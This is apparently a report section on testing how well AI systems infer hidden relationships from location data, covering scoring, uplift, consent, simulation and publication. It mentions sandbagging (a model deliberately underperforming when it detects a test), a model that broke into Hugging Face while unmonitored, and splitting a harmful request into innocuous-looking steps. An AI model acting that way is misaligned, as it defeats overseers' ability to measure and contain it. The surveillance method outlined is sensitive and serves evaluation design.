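**Scoring.** Each system should rank its reported pairs so testers can compare precision in the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The table above can't show whether A's top 5,500 pairs are as accurate as B's list or no more accurate than the rest of A's.

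The score should also reward a system for reporting nothing when the evidence is weak. Suppose a correct report earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. Reporting a pair then raises the expected score only if the report is more than 90% likely to be correct. B scores about +500, A scores about −4.5 million, and a system that reports nothing scores 0. The penalty should depend on the use, since a wrong name does much more harm on an arrest list than in a traffic study.

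If a system gives probabilities, testers can check whether about 90% of the pairs it rates at 90% actually have a relationship. The test should include some pairs with too few records to judge, for which "cannot tell" is the correct answer. A simulated town in which nobody knows anybody is also a useful control, because every relationship the system reports there is false.

### Uplift

A system could score highly on this test without changing what people can do. The relevant measure is *uplift*, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply a person does a task with an AI system than without it.

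The simplest comparison is with a standard script that weights each co-location by location entropy and reports the pairs that score above a cut-off. A programmer could write one in an afternoon, and testers can run it on the same data as the AI system. If the AI system doesn't outperform the script, its only advantage is that it is more convenient to use.

For the other comparison, testers would randomly assign both novices and experienced analysts to work with or without the AI system. Novices would probably gain more, since an expert already has the script. Such trials need a fair number of participants, because with ten people in each group, testers would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

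Here is an invented result for an analyst who earns $50 an hour:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's time | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost of the AI system | $0 | $50 |
| Ties reported | 25 | 60 |
| Real ties among them | 20 | 24 |
| Cost per correct tie | $100 | $12.50 |
| Cost per correct tie, if ruling out a false association costs $40 | $110 | $72.50 |

AI cuts the cost of each correct tie by a factor of eight in the fifth row but only about 1.5 in the last, because it produced seven times as many false associations. The last row applies only to users who check the results. A stalker who doesn't check them pays $12.50 per correct tie, and the people in the 36 wrongly linked pairs bear the consequences of the errors.

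The baseline also needs a date. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is better than comparing each model with the previous one. Ten successive 10% improvements would each seem small, but together they would improve results by a factor of 2.6. For co-location, the 2021 baseline is strong because the entropy formulas and walk2friends were public by then. AI uplift is more likely to appear in naming people and combining sources.

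A trial with analysts could also test whether fluent explanations make false associations more convincing, which is still an open question. Half of the analysts would see only a score for each pair, and the other half would also see the model's explanation. The testers could include pairs they knew to be strangers and count how many of these each group accepted as associated.

### Measuring ability apart from refusals

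Testers who count refusals as wrong answers will underestimate a model's ability. A model that refuses half of its tasks and finds 60% of the relationships in the rest would seem to have a recall of 30%. OpenAI avoids this problem in its tracked categories by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, with its most capable settings and the best available supporting software. The EU code has similar rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online in full. They give testers access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, where appropriate.

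Testers should measure refusals separately, on the product that the public can use. The test should include legitimate requests, such as an epidemiologist's, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. It should also include conversations with several turns, as Anthropic's tests do, because a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. For example, a user might first ask how often each pair of phones shares a grid cell, then ask the model to leave out busy places, and finally ask who lives at a certain address.

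How hard testers should try to draw out the ability depends on whom they are worried about. Signatories of the EU code commit to matching the skill of the relevant misusers, and the code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods. For co-location, the misusers range from a jealous ex-partner with a chatbot and a free evening to an intelligence agency with its own data and months to spare. Two levels of effort would cover most of this range:

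1. A novice uses the public product for a few hours, with plain instructions and no special software.
2. A team that includes a specialist in mobility data works for at least 20 days. It writes tools for the model and trains it further on known friendships.

Testers should report how precision and recall change as effort increases. If the results are still improving on the last day of testing, the final figures are only a minimum. OpenAI treats every one-time test as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model.

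A model might also recognize that it is in a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI can't work around sandbagging, its framework provides for replacing the measured result with a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. A simulated town could make sandbagging easier if its residents' movements look artificial.

### Whose movements to use

The best data would come from thousands of volunteers who share their phones' locations and report their relationships. The Copenhagen study had about 1,000 people, all from one university. Volunteers from one club or workplace are easier to recruit, but the base rate of relationships among them would be too high, as it was in the fraternity.

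Consent is harder to get for data about relationships than for most personal data because every relationship involves two people. If Anna agrees to take part and Ben doesn't, reporting that they are close reveals something about Ben. Testers should therefore score only pairs in which both people agreed to take part.

The test may also uncover real secrets that nobody planted. If software reports that two volunteers are having an affair, asking them about it could expose the affair. One solution is to ask everyone privately about 20 names, most of them random, so that a question doesn't reveal what the software inferred. The people who ask shouldn't know which names the software reported. That also prevents them from influencing the answers, and the EU code mentions this kind of blinding as a sign of a sound evaluation.

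**Simulation** avoids the consent problem and gives perfect ground truth for a town of any size, with as many concealed ties as the testers want, but the simulated meetings can be unrealistic. *Encounter-Driven City-Scale Human Mobility Generation with Large Language Models* compares simulated check-ins with real ones from Japan and New York. ELLMob, the best earlier method, simulates residents one at a time and reproduces an individual's habits fairly well. But only 14% of the groups that met in its Japanese simulation exactly matched a group that met in reality. When a language model also planned the encounters, the share rose to 50% in Japan and 71% in New York. The New York figure is uncertain because the data covered 226 people and the simulation produced 80 encounters.

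A test on simulated people partly measures how well a system guesses the simulator's rules for when friends meet. If friends in the simulation have dinner together every Friday, a system that looks for Friday dinners will do better there than in a real town. Simulations are still useful for comparing systems and finding gross errors, but an estimate of real-world precision should come from tests on volunteers.

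**Publishing the data** would let others check the results, but researchers often decide against it. The team that simulated Japan and New York withholds the raw traces and friendship records because they can expose people's movements and relationships even without names. It plans to publish only processing code, instructions for the models and aggregate statistics, as far as the terms of the original dataset allow. The precaution is sensible, although a version of that dataset with friend lists is already online. Removing names wouldn't protect volunteers in a new test, since a few points are usually enough to single out a trace. Code can also be sensitive, because a program that scores well in the test is a working surveillance tool.

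Keeping the test data secret makes mistakes harder to find, because nobody else can recalculate a published score such as 95%. As a compromise, an independent organization could keep the data and run the systems itself, releasing only the scores. Two provisions of the EU code would help. Signatories can show that a result is reproducible by giving data and code securely to the EU's AI Office without publishing them. They also promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs without permission, which matters when those inputs record a volunteer's movements.

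The computers also need protection from the AI systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. An agent that handles real location records should be monitored and have no internet access. Tests of whether an agent can name people need web access, so they should use only volunteers who have agreed to let an agent look them up.

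### Two kinds of harm

Good test results are hard to interpret because accurate and inaccurate inferences both do harm. An accurate one exposes a relationship that two people may have wanted to keep private. An inaccurate one links someone to a stranger, who may be a criminal suspect. In the town of 10,000, the two systems do these harms in very different proportions:

| Per 1,000 residents | System A | System B |
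|---|---|---|
| Real ties exposed | 3,000 | 500 |
| False associations | about 50,000 | about 50 |

A model with low precision can still be dangerous. A's precision is 5.7%, and each resident appears in about 100 of its false associations. If the police questioned the people in one of every 1,000 pairs on A's list, they would question 529 pairs, 499 of them because of a false association. With B they would question five or six pairs, probably no more than one of them by mistake.

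Detectives who follow up every lead and see the results would probably stop using a list on which 17 of 18 leads fail. But many false associations would never be checked this way. A jealous partner may treat a denial as proof of lying, and an analyst who finds no other evidence may conclude that the two people are hiding their relationship well.

B's high precision doesn't make it safe either. A perfect system would never link strangers, but it would expose every recorded tie in the town, including those of journalists and their sources. No level of accuracy makes the ability harmless, so a developer can't define a safe model by a maximum or minimum precision. It would be better to publish both rows of the table at several cut-offs, because how much each one matters depends on the use. During an epidemic, a false association may lead to an unnecessary test. In a country that arrests dissidents'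 friends, either a false or an accurate report could send someone to prison.

### Two objections

**Specialist software already does this**, and the NSA could do it in 2012, so testing whether a chatbot can score pairs is largely a waste of effort. Comparing the chatbot with a standard script would show how far the same is true of the rest of the task. But a lower price also matters under OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause it with existing tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An old method that has become cheap enough for an ex-partner to use could therefore count as net new.

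OpenAI's severity criterion is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it didn't meet the criteria, and tie inference would probably fail for the same reason. This is a reason not to treat tie inference like a biological weapon, but developers could still measure it. Google has introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that fall short of its critical ones, and may add more. Such a level would suit tie inference, as would a regular section in system cards, next to the results on refusals.

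Misusers can use a public benchmark to find the best model for surveillance, and can train a better one on the benchmark's data and answers. This is a good reason not to publish the volunteers' records, the tools that testers build or the instructions that work best, but a weaker reason not to run the test at all. The main formulas and check-in datasets with friend lists have been public for years, so a determined misuser can already compare models. The public, however, can't find out how often these systems wrongly link people unless someone tests them and publishes the result. Developers could still limit the benefit to misusers by publishing error rates in broad ranges.

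Deciding what to publish is hardest for results on concealment. Publishing which ways of hiding a meeting work would help both dissidents and criminals, and publishing which ones fail would also help the people searching for them. Testers could publish the overall recall for concealed ties and keep the breakdown by method private.

### Other inferences about people

Much of this design also works for testing how well AI systems infer someone's identity, health or politics. Testers still need to separate ability from refusals, give a system credit for saying that it can't tell, and compare it with a simple baseline. Correct and incorrect inferences can both cause harm here too, since a system can reveal that someone has HIV or wrongly claim it.

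Health and politics are facts about one person, so they require one judgement per person rather than one per pair. For 10,000 people, that means 10,000 judgements instead of about 50 million. Consent is also simpler, although one person's health can reveal something about their relatives.

Each inference also has its own difficulties:

- **Identity.** Every record has one true owner, so the ground truth is clearer than for friendship. The hard negatives are people with the same name, employer or building, and the test should include records whose owner can't be found at all.
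- **Health.** Many conditions are rare, so false alarms are again a problem. If 1% of people have a condition and a system has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, only about 8% of its reports are right. The hard negatives are people who go to the same places for other reasons. A phone that regularly spends eight hours a day in a cancer ward probably belongs to a nurse.
- **Politics.** Where two parties have about equal support, half of the population really does belong to each side, so a balanced test is close to reality. The risk here is a system that only repeats the majority view of each neighbourhood. Where 65% of residents vote for one party, it would be right 65% of the time without learning anything about any individual. Testers should therefore count only the improvement over that guess.
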